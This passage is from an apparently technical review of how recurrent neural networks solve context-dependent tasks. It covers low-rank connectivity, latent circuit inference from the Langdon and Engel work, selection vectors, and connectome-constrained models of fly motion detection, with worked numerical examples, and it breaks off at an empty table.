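When ga exceeds 1, the feedback grows until the units reach the flat part of tanh. The network then has two stable states, one with high κ and one with low κ, and a strong enough input along n can push it from the low state to the high one. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used this jump to build a network for a task in which a cue sets the context. The network has to respond to stimulus A and ignore stimulus B in context A, and do the opposite in context B.

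The network's weights contain two rank-one parts. The reading vector of the first part overlaps with stimulus A, the reading vector of the second overlaps with stimulus B, and both writing vectors overlap with the output weights. Within each part, the reading and writing vectors also overlap with each other along the direction of one of the context cues, so the cue sets how strong a stimulus must be to move the network from its low state to its high state. In context A, stimulus A takes the network to the high state and produces an output. In context B, the threshold is higher and the same stimulus leaves the network in the low state.

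The same design can handle a harder task, in which both features are present and fluctuate over time, and the network must respond if the average of the relevant one exceeds a threshold. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used the theory to choose the vectors and confirmed in simulations that the networks worked. As with the hand-built curve detectors, their result shows that the mechanism is sufficient, but not that training would find it. They say other solutions certainly exist.

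The design predicts that, in real brains, units that respond strongly to context should on average have stronger connections with each other. Both vectors of a pair contain the cue's input pattern, so the weight between two units includes the product of their responses to the cue. This product makes the weight more positive if the cue pushes both units in the same direction and more negative if it pushes them in opposite directions.

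Testing this would be difficult. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic warn that the correlation may be weak because the computation needs only very weak structure. With the sizes assumed above, the correlation would be about 1/60, and detecting it at three standard errors would require roughly 30,000 measured pairs.

### When the units need to form groups

Changing the gain of every unit equally cannot select one of two features. Suppose a stimulus has features A and B, whose overlaps with n are b_A and b_B. The response of a rank-one network is g(b_A + b_B) / (1 − ga), so changing the gain scales the contributions of both features by the same factor. If b_A is 1 and b_B is −1, the response is zero at any gain.

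Two groups of units solve the problem. Suppose that feature A overlaps with n only in the first group and feature B only in the second, and that each group contributes 0.45 to a. If the groups have gains g1 and g2, the response is

κ = (g1 b_A + g2 b_B) / (1 − 0.45 g1 − 0.45 g2).

Each cue reduces one group's gain to 0.1 by pushing its units onto the flat part of tanh.

| Cue | g1 | g2 | Response to b_A = 1, b_B = −1 |
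|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| attend to A | 1 | 0.1 | 1.78 |
| attend to B | 0.1 | 1 | −1.78 |

A network with a single rank-one pattern can give opposite answers to the same stimulus. *Disentangling the Roles of Dimensionality and Cell Classes in Neural Computations* (Dubreuil and colleagues, 2019) describes how, in networks trained on neuroscience tasks, the rank determines the space in which the dynamics can take place, while several classes of units allow the network to switch between different dynamics within that space. In *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, a rank-one matrix was enough for a network trained on a context-dependent task, and the theory predicts the response from the overlaps in each group of units.

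To find the groups, Ostojic and Fusi describe a "connectivity space" in which each unit is a point whose coordinates are the weights it receives and sends out. If the points form one random cloud, the overlaps summarise the network, but if they form several, a summary requires the overlaps within each cloud.

A good test is to fit one cloud to a trained network, draw new units from it at random, and see whether the new network still works. On a task that requires choosing between two features according to context, networks drawn from a single cloud perform poorly, and neither a higher rank nor some retraining fully restores performance. Two clouds are enough to restore it. But training with different settings can produce three groups that contribute to the task and a fourth that doesn't, so the task doesn't determine the number of groups.

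Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's network seems to contradict this, since it handles context without separate groups. The difference may come from the networks' tasks. Theirs only has to detect whether the relevant feature is strong enough, which a movable threshold can do, whereas the network in the table has to output the feature's sign.

The rank does not identify the mechanism either. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* describes a hand-built rank-three network with 30,000 units in three equal groups. The first group receives the stimulus and passes it to intermediate variables. The other two groups, which the context acts on, pass those variables on to the decision. Networks of rank one, two and three can therefore all handle context, and only the vectors and groups show how each one does it.

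### Networks trained without a limit on rank

Networks trained in the ordinary way have no separate low-rank part to inspect, but Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic point out that a low-rank matrix can approximate any matrix. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one parts ordered by size, and keeping the largest few gives the approximation. They conjecture that this low-dimensional structure determines what a network computes, and offer this as a working hypothesis for reverse-engineering trained networks.

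Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, tested how well this works. They trained 20 networks of 100 units each on each of two tasks, with no constraint on the weights. In one task, a cue determined which of two noisy inputs the network had to add up over time. In the other, the network had to produce a sine wave of a given frequency.

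Keeping only the largest parts did little to simplify the networks. In the example networks, Krause and colleagues needed 88 of the 100 parts for the context task and 86 for the sine task, even though they accepted an error up to four times the original. Yet fewer than ten dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variance in the networks' activity.

Adding a part could make performance worse. One network correctly moved towards opposite choices on two types of trial with 60 parts, but made the same choice on both with 61. The extra part changed the dynamics only slightly, near the start of the trial, but this was enough to send the activity towards the wrong endpoint, and nothing later corrected it.

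Krause and colleagues therefore ranked directions by their effect on the network's next step instead of by size. They sampled over a hundred states from the network's average trajectories and, at each one, looked for the direction whose removal from the weight matrix would most change the next step. They then combined the results into a set of "operative dimensions".

| Task | Largest parts needed | Operative dimensions needed, output patterns | Operative dimensions needed, input patterns |
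|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Sine wave generation | 86 | 29 | 41 |

The directions that mattered most were only weakly aligned with the directions of the largest weights, probably because much of the matrix is left over from before training. The sizes of the matrix's parts changed little during training and depended strongly on the rank of the initial random matrix. A large part has little effect if the activity rarely enters the direction it reads, just as the weight on a pixel that is always black has little effect.

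If r is the vector of activities and W the weight matrix, removing an output direction d changes the next step in proportion to the overlap of d with Wr, the network's recurrent input at that moment. The change is greatest when d points along Wr. The operative output dimensions therefore summarize the recurrent inputs across the sampled states. They depend on both the weights and the activity, so they cannot be found from the weights alone.

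This dependence on activity makes the method useful for studying context. When Krause and colleagues calculated the dimensions separately for each context cue, the two sets were only weakly aligned, and a network rebuilt from one context's dimensions performed poorly in the other. The dimensions calculated separately for each choice were much more closely aligned. The network thus seems to use different parts of the same weight matrix in each context, which was not apparent from the matrix or from individual units.

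The method guarantees accuracy only at the sampled states. Sampling random states, or too few states along the trajectories, gave much poorer results. Krause and colleagues leave open whether the approach extends to harder problems.

### What the smaller patterns do

Krause and colleagues conclude that the rest of the matrix plays essentially no role in solving the task. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, found that it does matter in networks that must handle unfamiliar inputs. Their networks controlled a simulated animal that earned a reward for stopping between positions 95 and 105 on a track 200 units long. On half the trials no signal marked the reward zone, so the network had to track the animal's location by adding up its speed over time.

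The low-rank approximation described the main computation well. Activity along the two largest components of the matrix closely followed location, and a network with only the five largest earned over 75% of the rewards. But the network needed at least 224 components to earn more than 99%. At half the usual speed, a network reduced to 128 components earned no rewards on trials without the signal.

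Hawes and Nolan traced the problem to error correction. When they changed the speed for a single step, the two largest parts estimated the new location incorrectly, and the full network corrected the error on the next step. If they first reduced the matrix to those two parts, the error remained. Removing the smaller parts' inputs to either of the two largest parts reduced the reward on unmarked trials to zero, while removing inputs to the smaller parts had little effect.

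The figure of 224 probably overstates how many directions the network needs, because Hawes and Nolan added the parts in order of size, which worked badly for Krause and colleagues too. But the experiments on connections between parts don't depend on that count, and they are good evidence that many weak patterns can together do something essential, and that testing a simplified network only on familiar inputs may miss it.

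A second task, set in a two-dimensional maze, gave a similar result. With 64 parts, the simplified network earned as much reward as the full network, but it took less efficient routes and represented its location less accurately. Comparing only rewards would not have revealed these differences.

### Different eigenvalues, same task

Researchers also often summarise a recurrent matrix by its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches the patterns whose direction it leaves unchanged. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix form a cloud around zero, called the bulk. A rank-one part has one nonzero eigenvalue, which is the overlap a from the gain calculation. If it is large enough, it lies outside the bulk and is called an outlier.

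Outlying eigenvalues can reveal simple structure in a high-rank matrix. Herbert and Ostojic (2022), in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, randomly removed connections from low-rank networks, which made the matrices formally full-rank. The eigenvalues still formed a bulk with isolated outliers. But eigenvalues don't measure the overlap b with the stimulus. If m and n don't overlap, the rank-one part has no nonzero eigenvalue, yet it still responds to any stimulus that overlaps with n.

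Networks trained on the same task can also have quite different eigenvalues. In *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) introduced a single setting that controls how much training restructures the recurrent weights. When the setting is near zero, these weights stay random and the network effectively learns only its output weights. At higher settings, training moves some eigenvalues out of the bulk, and these outliers carry the timing the task requires.

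Clark and colleagues trained a family of such networks to reproduce the activity of eight muscles recorded while a macaque reached for targets. All were about equally accurate, but their internal dynamics differed systematically. The networks with random recurrent weights matched recordings from the animal's motor cortex poorly, and modest restructuring improved the match considerably. In nonlinear networks more generally, greater restructuring replaced chaotic activity with orderly dynamics that continued correctly beyond the period covered by training. The eigenvalues therefore revealed little about which task a network had learned, but they helped predict how it would behave after that period.

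Activity is not a reliable guide to the weights either. The activity in Krause and colleagues' networks was already low-dimensional before training, when the weights were random. Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025), in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, found that even a low-rank network can have high-dimensional activity if its noisy inputs are high-dimensional. According to *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), structure in the weights can greatly change a network's collective activity without visibly affecting the activity of single neurons.

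## Context-dependent choice in trained recurrent networks

Several of the networks in the last section had to choose between two features according to a cue, a task that goes back to an experiment by Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. They showed two macaques a cloud of moving, coloured dots. Depending on the cue, the animal had to judge either the main direction of movement or the main colour, and answered by looking at one of two targets. The strengths of the motion and colour signals varied at random, so the irrelevant feature often pointed to the wrong target.

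Both monkeys learned to rely mostly on the relevant feature. Mante and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps control behaviour. They found no sign that sensory areas filter out the irrelevant feature before it reaches this region, which had been a popular explanation for the monkeys' ability. They treated the activity of all the recorded units as a point in a space with one axis per unit, and used linear regression to find the directions that best tracked motion, colour, context and choice. Activity along the direction that best tracked motion reflected the motion of the dots even when the monkey was judging colour. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) also found that prefrontal activity encodes both relevant and irrelevant features, in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*.

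Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on the task. The network reproduced the main properties of the recordings, and they proposed that it selects the relevant feature through its dynamics, without suppressing the irrelevant one. Twelve years later, Christopher Langdon and Tatiana Engel examined similar networks and concluded that units representing the context inhibit the irrelevant feature.

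### The selection vector

According to Mante and colleagues, the network stores its evidence on an approximate line attractor, a row of states at which the activity can rest. The activity's position on this line represents the evidence so far, with one choice towards each end. New evidence pushes the activity off the line, and the recurrent connections bring it back, usually to a different point. How far along the line it moves depends on the direction of the push and on a second direction, the selection vector.

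A two-variable example shows how this works. Let c be the position along the line, and let m be activity off the line that represents motion. Suppose that

dm/dt = −m and dc/dt = k m.

A pulse of motion evidence raises m to 1. As m decays to zero, it pushes c along the line by a total of k. In the coordinates (m, c), the pulse is the input vector i = (1, 0) and the selection vector is s = (k, 1). Their dot product, s · i, is the displacement k. If k is 0.5 in the motion context and 0.05 in the colour context, the same pulse moves the choice ten times as far when motion is relevant. A recording of m would look identical in both contexts, so this mechanism can explain how a network could represent the irrelevant feature even though that feature barely affects its choice.

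Because k is an effective connection, the cue can change it by moving units to a steeper or flatter part of their nonlinearity. The selection vector depends on all the network's weights together, each multiplied by such a slope, so calculating it from the recurrent weights requires first finding where the network's activity settles in each context.

### Fitting a small circuit to a large network

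Neuroscientists explained tasks of this kind with hand-built circuits long before they trained networks on them. In these circuits, a few nodes stand for contexts, features and choices, and each context node inhibits the nodes for features that are irrelevant in that context. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (Langdon and Engel, 2025) presents a method for testing whether a large trained network contains such a circuit.

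The networks have 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory. They receive six inputs, one for each of the two contexts and one each for leftward motion, rightward motion, red and green. Red and rightward motion indicate a right choice, and green and leftward motion indicate a left choice. The context cue disappears before the dots appear, so the network has to keep the context in memory. After training, individual units respond to mixtures of these variables, and the recurrent weight matrix has no obvious structure.

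The method begins with a circuit of eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. The nodes' activities, x, follow the same kind of equation as the large network's units,

dx/dt = −x + ReLU(w x + w_in u),

where u is the task input and w holds the 64 connections among the nodes. Langdon and Engel assume that the activity y of the 50 units is approximately Q x. The matrix Q, called the embedding, has one column per node, and each column is a pattern of activity across the 50 units. The columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. A computer then adjusts Q and the circuit's weights together until Q x reproduces the large network's activity and the circuit also produces the right outputs.

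Langdon and Engel ran this fit from 100 random starting points and kept the ten best results, whose connections were almost the same (an average correlation of 0.98). In their main example, the fitted circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in the network's activity on new trials. Each feature node excited the correct choice node. The motion-context node inhibited both colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibited both motion nodes.

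A close fit doesn't prove that the large network works this way, but it implies something about the weights. If Q x follows the activity at every moment, it must also follow how the activity changes, so the two systems' equations have to agree:

Qᵀ ReLU(W Q x + W_in u) = ReLU(w x + w_in u).

When every unit is on, the ReLUs drop out. If this holds for a wide enough range of x and u, the terms on each side must match, which gives

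Qᵀ W Q = w.

The large network's weights, projected onto the patterns in Q, should therefore equal the small circuit's weights. W doesn't need to have low rank, because the equation concerns only what W does within the eight patterns. Langdon and Engel expect it to hold only approximately, since real trials cover a narrow range of states and inputs and the fit is never perfect.

The left side of the equation adds up many weights. Suppose a context pattern consists of entries of 0.6 for unit A and 0.8 for unit B, and a colour pattern consists of entries of 0.8 for unit C and 0.6 for unit D.

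| Connection | Weight | Entry of sending unit | Entry of receiving unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| A to D | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| B to C | −1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.96 |
| B to D | −1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.48 |

The contributions add up to −1.02, so the context pattern as a whole inhibits the colour pattern, even though two of the four connections are excitatory. Someone reading the weights one at a time would have no reason to combine them in these proportions.

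The fitting procedure never uses W, so comparing Qᵀ W Q with w is a real test. Langdon and Engel found a correlation of 0.89, which is a close match, though it leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained and would not reveal a difference in overall scale. The weights confirm the circuit, but only when projected onto patterns obtained from recordings of the network's activity.

### Editing a pattern of weights

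The equation also implies that adding the rank-one matrix δ q_i q_jᵀ to the large network's weights W strengthens the small circuit's connection from node j to node i by δ and leaves its other connections unchanged. Here q_i and q_j are the two nodes' columns of Q. In the table's example, with δ = 1, this raises the four weights by 0.48, 0.36, 0.64 and 0.48. Multiplied by the same entries as before, these changes add up to 1.

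Langdon and Engel used such edits to test two predictions. They first weakened the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes. This made colour affect choices on motion trials in the small circuit, and the corresponding edit had a similar effect in the large network. They also weakened the connection from the red node to the right-choice node. As predicted, both the small circuit and the large network then chose right less often on colour trials.

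These results are stronger evidence than the correlation. Damaging a network at random would probably make it less accurate, but there is no reason for its errors to follow the colour of the dots on motion trials. The reading thus meets Olah and colleagues' criterion of predicting what happens when the weights change, although the prediction concerns patterns spread over many weights rather than individual weights.

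### Information the network doesn't use

Langdon and Engel used their own networks to investigate why regression found the irrelevant feature in the activity if context suppresses that feature. They trained a linear decoder, a weighted sum of the units' activities, to estimate the strength and direction of the motion. Motion was as visible along the decoder's axis on colour trials as on motion trials, but the motion signal along the latent circuit's motion axis in the same network was much weaker on colour trials.

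They then added activity to the network along each axis. Adding it along the latent circuit's axis, in the direction of rightward motion, shifted the network's choices to the right on motion trials. Adding the same amount along the decoder's axis had little effect.

The gating network from the beginning of this report, with h = ReLU(x − 2c) and an output of 3h, can show how this happens. Suppose it has a second hidden unit that copies x and has an outgoing weight of zero. A decoder trained to recover x would rely entirely on the copy, which is accurate whether or not the cue is present, so the cue would appear not to suppress x at all. But changing the copy has no effect on the output, whereas raising h by 1 raises the output by 3.

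A decoder finds a direction in which information is available, but the network may not use that direction. The regression results of Mante and colleagues and of Aoi and colleagues therefore don't rule out suppression. They do show that the prefrontal cortex receives the irrelevant feature in some form, which is compatible with the latent circuit model.

### Monkeys again

Langdon and Engel also fitted their circuit to Mante and colleagues' recordings. Along the circuit's motion and colour axes, neural activity in both monkeys reflected each feature significantly less when it was irrelevant, and in the fitted connections, context nodes again inhibited irrelevant features. When they refitted the circuit without connections among its nodes, the irrelevant features were less suppressed, as in the earlier regression analyses.

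The evidence from the monkeys is much weaker than the evidence from the artificial networks. The eight patterns explained only 11% of the variance in one monkey's activity and 7% in the other's. Langdon and Engel point out that other researchers have reported similar shares of task-related activity in the prefrontal cortex, and the version without connections explained only 0.6% and 1.1%. But with around nine tenths of the variance unexplained, the circuit could be missing an important part of the mechanism. Langdon and Engel also had no map of the monkeys' synapses to compare with the fitted weights, and could not edit the connections to see whether the monkeys' choices changed.

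If suppression produces correct choices, it should be weaker when the monkey makes an error, at least on trials in which motion and colour indicate different targets. Langdon and Engel found this weaker suppression in both monkeys and both contexts. The result links the fitted patterns to behaviour but doesn't establish which caused the other.

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) also analysed prefrontal recordings in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*. They compared two models, one in which the recurrent dynamics change with context and one in which the inputs change slightly instead. Both described the activity equally well, so the recordings are consistent with either mechanism.

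### One mechanism or two?

Langdon and Engel also found a selection vector in their inhibitory networks. They conclude that it is a local linear description of the same mechanism, summarising how the inhibitory circuit affects small changes in activity around a resting state. On this view, Mante and colleagues described the network's dynamics correctly but did not identify the connections that produce them.

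Suppose that a motion unit drives the choice through a weight of 0.5. In the motion context, the unit's nonlinearity has a slope of 1. In the colour context, inhibition moves the unit to a flatter part of the curve, where the slope is 0.1. One can describe the unit by its total input, before the nonlinearity, or by its output.

| Description of the unit | Context | Motion entry of i | Motion entry of s | Effect on choice |
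|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total input | motion | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total input | colour | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Output | motion | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output | colour | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The same network, with the same weights and choices, can be described in terms of total inputs or outputs. In terms of total inputs, the evidence arrives at full strength in both contexts and the selection vector changes. In terms of outputs, the selection vector stays the same and the evidence is weaker in the colour context.

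Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, showed that this ambiguity affected the original result. Mante and colleagues had described their network in terms of total inputs. In that description, for the kind of inputs their network received, the whole effect of context has to appear as a change in the selection vector, whatever the mechanism. Finding such a change in an inhibitory network is therefore little evidence of whether the two accounts agree.

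Pagan and colleagues used the description in terms of outputs, which can separate the possibilities. They divide the difference that context makes to s · i into three parts:

- a change in the selection vector;
- a change in the input along the line attractor, which affects the choice immediately (direct input modulation);
- a change in the input at right angles to the line, which affects the choice only after the recurrent connections have acted on it (indirect input modulation).

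The shares of the parts determine each network's position inside a triangle, with one pure mechanism at each corner. The inhibited motion unit in the table belongs at the corner for indirect input modulation, because its output changes but its onward connection doesn't. Pagan and colleagues place an idealised "latent network solution" at the same corner. This solution is apparently an earlier version of Langdon and Engel's circuit.

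However, when Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of their own, most ended up near the corner for changes in the selection vector. In those networks, the feature arrives at nearly full strength, and the cue seems to act later, by changing the slopes of the units that carry the feature on to the choice, much as in the rank-three network with intermediate variables described above. A network with a rank-one recurrent matrix cannot do this, because the selection vector can change only if the rank is at least two.

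The two accounts therefore seem to describe the same mechanism in some networks and different mechanisms in others. This may be because the types of network differ. Langdon and Engel's units have outputs that are never negative, and each unit either excites or inhibits all its targets. Pagan and colleagues used tanh units, whose outputs can have either sign. Langdon and Engel found the same suppression with smoother nonlinearities, but the one they describe, Softplus, is a rounded ReLU and is also never negative. Calculating where Langdon and Engel's networks lie in the triangle, and fitting latent circuits to the networks that Pagan and colleagues trained, would be informative.

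### Nodes chosen in advance

Langdon and Engel decided before fitting that the circuit would have eight nodes and what each would represent. This makes the result easy to interpret but limits what the method can find. The two choice nodes receive both features, so changing their gain cannot select one feature. With only one node for each variable, the most obvious alternative is to inhibit the feature nodes. If a network used intermediate units to select a feature, the circuit would have no nodes to represent them.

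Langdon and Engel checked whether the task alone determined the connections. They shuffled the network's activity among trials while keeping the correct relation between inputs and outputs, and fitted new circuits to the shuffled data. These circuits also performed the task well, but their connections varied more than those of circuits fitted to the real activity, so the activity does constrain the connections. The match with W and the effects of the edits are stronger evidence that the circuit is present in the network, because a circuit imposed by the choice of nodes would not be expected to pass either test.

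Those tests cover only the patterns the method found, and smaller patterns might still matter on unusual inputs, as they did in Hawes and Nolan's navigation networks. Langdon and Engel report that the fitted circuit also predicts the network's responses to inputs outside the training range, which makes a large omission less likely here.

### What ordinary training tends to find

To see whether the result was typical, Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks from different random starting weights and fitted circuits to each. The circuits fell into three clusters. In the largest, the two contexts and the two choices had connections of about equal strength. In the other two, the connections were unequal, and stronger inhibition of some feature nodes was offset by stronger self-excitation of the same nodes. A circuit fitted the activity of networks in its own cluster significantly better than that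 of networks in another. But context inhibited the irrelevant features in all three clusters.

The agreement among the 200 networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all came from the same training procedure. Langdon and Engel acknowledge that settings such as the size of the initial weights may influence which solution a network reaches. Pagan and colleagues showed that training can leave out many workable solutions. Starting from trained networks, they used their equations to construct networks at any chosen point in the triangle, including regions that training rarely reached. All of these networks performed the task, and regression analysis of their activity gave results similar to those from animal recordings.

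Animals may use more of these possibilities than trained networks do. Pagan and colleagues taught rats a version of the task with sounds, in which they judged either the location or the pitch of a series of clicks. In recordings from seven rats, the effect of context appeared almost immediately in some and built up gradually in others, and its speed could differ between location and pitch in the same animal. The speed also correlated with how much weight the rat gave to early and late clicks (r = −0.73), in the direction the theory predicted. Direct input modulation acts fast and the other two mechanisms act slowly, so the rats probably differed in how much they relied on direct input modulation. The recordings could not distinguish between the two slow mechanisms, which is the distinction that matters for comparing Langdon and Engel's circuit with the networks that Pagan and colleagues trained.

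The triangle covers only networks with line attractors. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for solutions without them. They trained 40 ordinary networks on a version of the task, using four sizes of initial weights and ten random starts for each. All 40 networks developed a line attractor for each context. Qian and Pehlevan then trained more networks with a penalty that increased the more accurately a linear function of the new network's activity could predict the activity of one trained earlier.

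The penalised networks learned to add up the relevant input without storing the total on a line of resting states. Their activity oscillated, and the shape of the oscillation differed between contexts. A linear decoder could no longer reliably recover the irrelevant feature from the first penalised network. Ordinary networks usually performed better under the training conditions, but the second penalised network did moderately better than they did when the input was very noisy. The second network's solution was therefore workable, though none of the 40 ordinary networks had found it.

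Qian and Pehlevan accept that such networks may be poor models of the brain, because brain recordings from this task show steady linear representations of both features. But they show that suppression in all 200 of Langdon and Engel's networks is evidence about what one kind of training produces, not about what the task requires. The interpretation of any single network still depends on the tests of its own weights. An oscillating network would be another good test of the method, since the eight-node circuit should fit it badly.

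## Predicting activity from a known wiring diagram

Langdon and Engel had recordings of the monkeys' neurons but no map of the connections among them. For the fruit fly and some other small animals, researchers have the opposite. Their map, called a connectome, is made with electron microscopes and shows the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses between them. The connectome doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds to its input or how close it is to its threshold. This is like knowing an artificial network's connections but not its gains and biases.

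The missing numbers can determine whether a response depends on context. Suppose the gating network's hidden unit has an unknown bias b, so h = ReLU(x − 2c + b), while the three weights stay the same and the output is still 3h.

| Bias b | Output for x = 1 without the cue | Output for x = 1 with the cue | Effective connection from x, without and with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 and 0 |
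| 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 and 3 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

With a bias of 0, the cue switches the stimulus off. With a bias of 2, the cue lowers the output by 6 but leaves the network just as sensitive to x. With a bias of −2, the cue has no effect on this stimulus.

A few recordings can sometimes determine the missing numbers. If the unit also has an unknown gain g, its output while it is on is 3g(1 + b) without the cue and 3g(b − 1) with it. Recorded outputs of 9 and 3 therefore require g = 1 and b = 2. Outputs of 3 and 0 are less informative, because a zero shows only that the unit was off. Both a gain of 1 with a bias of 0 and a gain of 2 with a bias of −0.5 would produce them. These two settings give different outputs, 6 and 9, when x rises to 2.

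### Students with a teacher's wiring

*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) examines how much recordings from a sample of neurons help predict activity in recurrent networks. One network, the teacher, stands in for a brain with a known connectome. A second, the student, has the teacher's connections but not its single-neuron parameters, such as gains and biases. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a sample of the teacher's neurons. Two of the teachers used real wiring, from a circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and one that tracks heading in adult flies.

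Recordings from a small number of neurons were enough to infer the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance. The minimum number depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on the number of units. A plausible reason is that if the activity of a thousand units varies along only five dimensions, five numbers describe the whole network's activity at each moment, and recording a few well-chosen units can determine them. The theory can also be used to estimate which neurons are most worth recording.

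Without the connectome, the inference failed, possibly because units can be rescaled. If a unit's outgoing weight is unknown, many levels of activity in that unit could produce the same output. A student can then match every recorded unit and still be completely wrong about the others.

Even with the connectome, predictions that are "well above chance" can still have large errors. Fitting a student network only requires finding its teacher's parameters, but a model of a real brain may also have the wrong equations.

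A match in one condition also may not hold in another. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) considers circuits whose connections stay fixed while the properties of their neurons change. Neurons with very different properties can behave alike in isolation but react very differently to the same change, just as the two settings of gain and bias agreed at x = 1 but not at x = 2.

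### A model of the fly's motion detectors

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) fit their model by training it on a task rather than on neural recordings, assuming that the circuit's parameters must allow it to perform its function.

The circuit is part of the fly's optic lobe, which processes signals from the eye in a regular grid of columns. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Each neuron is a simple unit with a thresholded output, much like a ReLU. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses in the connectome multiplied by a strength per synapse, which is the same for all connections from one cell type to another. Data on neurotransmitters and receptors determine whether a connection excites or inhibits.

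Because neurons of the same type also share a time constant and a resting voltage, only 734 parameters remain free. Lappalainen and colleagues trained these on video sequences so that the model could estimate how each part of the image was moving. A small decoder computed this estimate from the neurons' activity at a single moment, so it could not detect motion without the model. The team trained 50 models from the same connectome and compared them with results from 26 earlier studies.

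Some cells in the fly's visual system respond more to light getting brighter, and others to light getting dimmer. Experiments had established the preference of 32 cell types. The median prediction was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and that the cells feeding them don't detect motion. One clear mistake was the model's prediction that Tm4, a cell type that feeds T5, would become more active after a brief flash.

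To detect the direction of motion, a cell needs lopsided inputs from several columns. Lappalainen and colleagues estimated that 19 cell types have such inputs, but their models predicted that only 12 of them detect motion, so looking for this wiring pattern would not have been enough to identify the motion detectors. Some of these predictions concern cells that nobody had tested, and they may be wrong.

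### What the task added

The 32 correct predictions of a cell's preference for light or dark depended less on training than might be expected, because models with the full connectome and random parameters were also accurate. These models needed the sign of each connection, probably because a cell's preference depends largely on how many inhibitory steps lie between it and the eye. Training mattered more for predicting responses to motion.

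| Information given to the model | Preference for light or dark | Whether T4 and T5 detect direction | Which direction they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full connectome, random parameters | accurate | poor | poor |
| Connections and signs but no synapse counts, trained on the task | accurate | accurate | poor |
| Full connectome, trained on the task | accurate | accurate | accurate |

When Lappalainen and colleagues gave the models only the connections between cell types, without those between individual neurons, the models predicted activity poorly even after training.

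Even with the full connectome and the task, training did not produce the same solution in every model. T4c, a subtype of T4, prefers upward motion in real flies. Across the 50 models, it preferred upward motion in one group, preferred downward motion in a second, and had no preference in a third. The groups' average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The correct group's error was less than 0.4% lower than that of the group with the opposite preference.

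The models that predict T4c's preferred direction correctly and those that predict the opposite direction have the same wiring. T4c receives excitation from the centre of its field of view and inhibition from cells called Mi4 and Mi9 on either side. In the correct models, Mi4 responds to light and inhibits T4c from above, after a delay. An upward-moving edge reaches the centre first, so T4c responds before the inhibition arrives. A downward-moving edge reaches the Mi4 side first, so the delayed inhibition arrives with the excitation and suppresses it. In the models with the opposite preference, Mi4 and Mi9 have swapped their preferences for light and dark, so a bright edge triggers inhibition from below.

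Measuring only the preferred direction of T4c could therefore be enough to discard the wrong models and learn what Mi4 and Mi9 respond to. This fits Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding that a few recordings can resolve much of the uncertainty that the wiring leaves. Task performance also helps identify the better models, but less decisively. Its correlation with how well the models predicted direction selectivity was 0.60.

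Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when the method should work. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict each network's activity from its connections and the task. When they knew which units were connected but not how strongly, the median correlation between real and predicted responses was 0.85 in networks with 10% of possible connections and 0.38 in those with 80%, because sparse networks have fewer unknown strengths. When they also had noisy estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. The fly model falls between these two cases, because synapse counts indicate relative strengths within a pair of cell types but not absolute ones.

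The fly's motion detectors suited this method well. Decades of experiments had already shown what the circuit does, so Lappalainen and colleagues could pick a suitable task, and they could sort the neurons reliably into types. When they grouped the neurons only as excitatory or inhibitory, the trained models did no better than models with random parameters. They also left out neuromodulation, so their model doesn't predict how a neuron's response changes with the fly's internal state.

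### Which connections must exist

Biswas and Fitzgerald (2020), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, inferred connections from responses. For networks of ReLU-like units, they worked out all the weight configurations that can produce a given set of steady responses. If a connection's weight has the same sign in all of them, that connection must exist.

Suppose a unit computes y = ReLU(w1x1 + w2x2) and outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. Without the ReLU, these responses would require w1 + w2 = 1 and w1 − w2 = 0, so both weights would be 0.5. With the ReLU, w1 + w2 must still be 1, but w1 − w2 can be zero or negative, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit.

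| w1 | w2 | Response to (1, 1) | Response to (1, −1) | Response to a new input, (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
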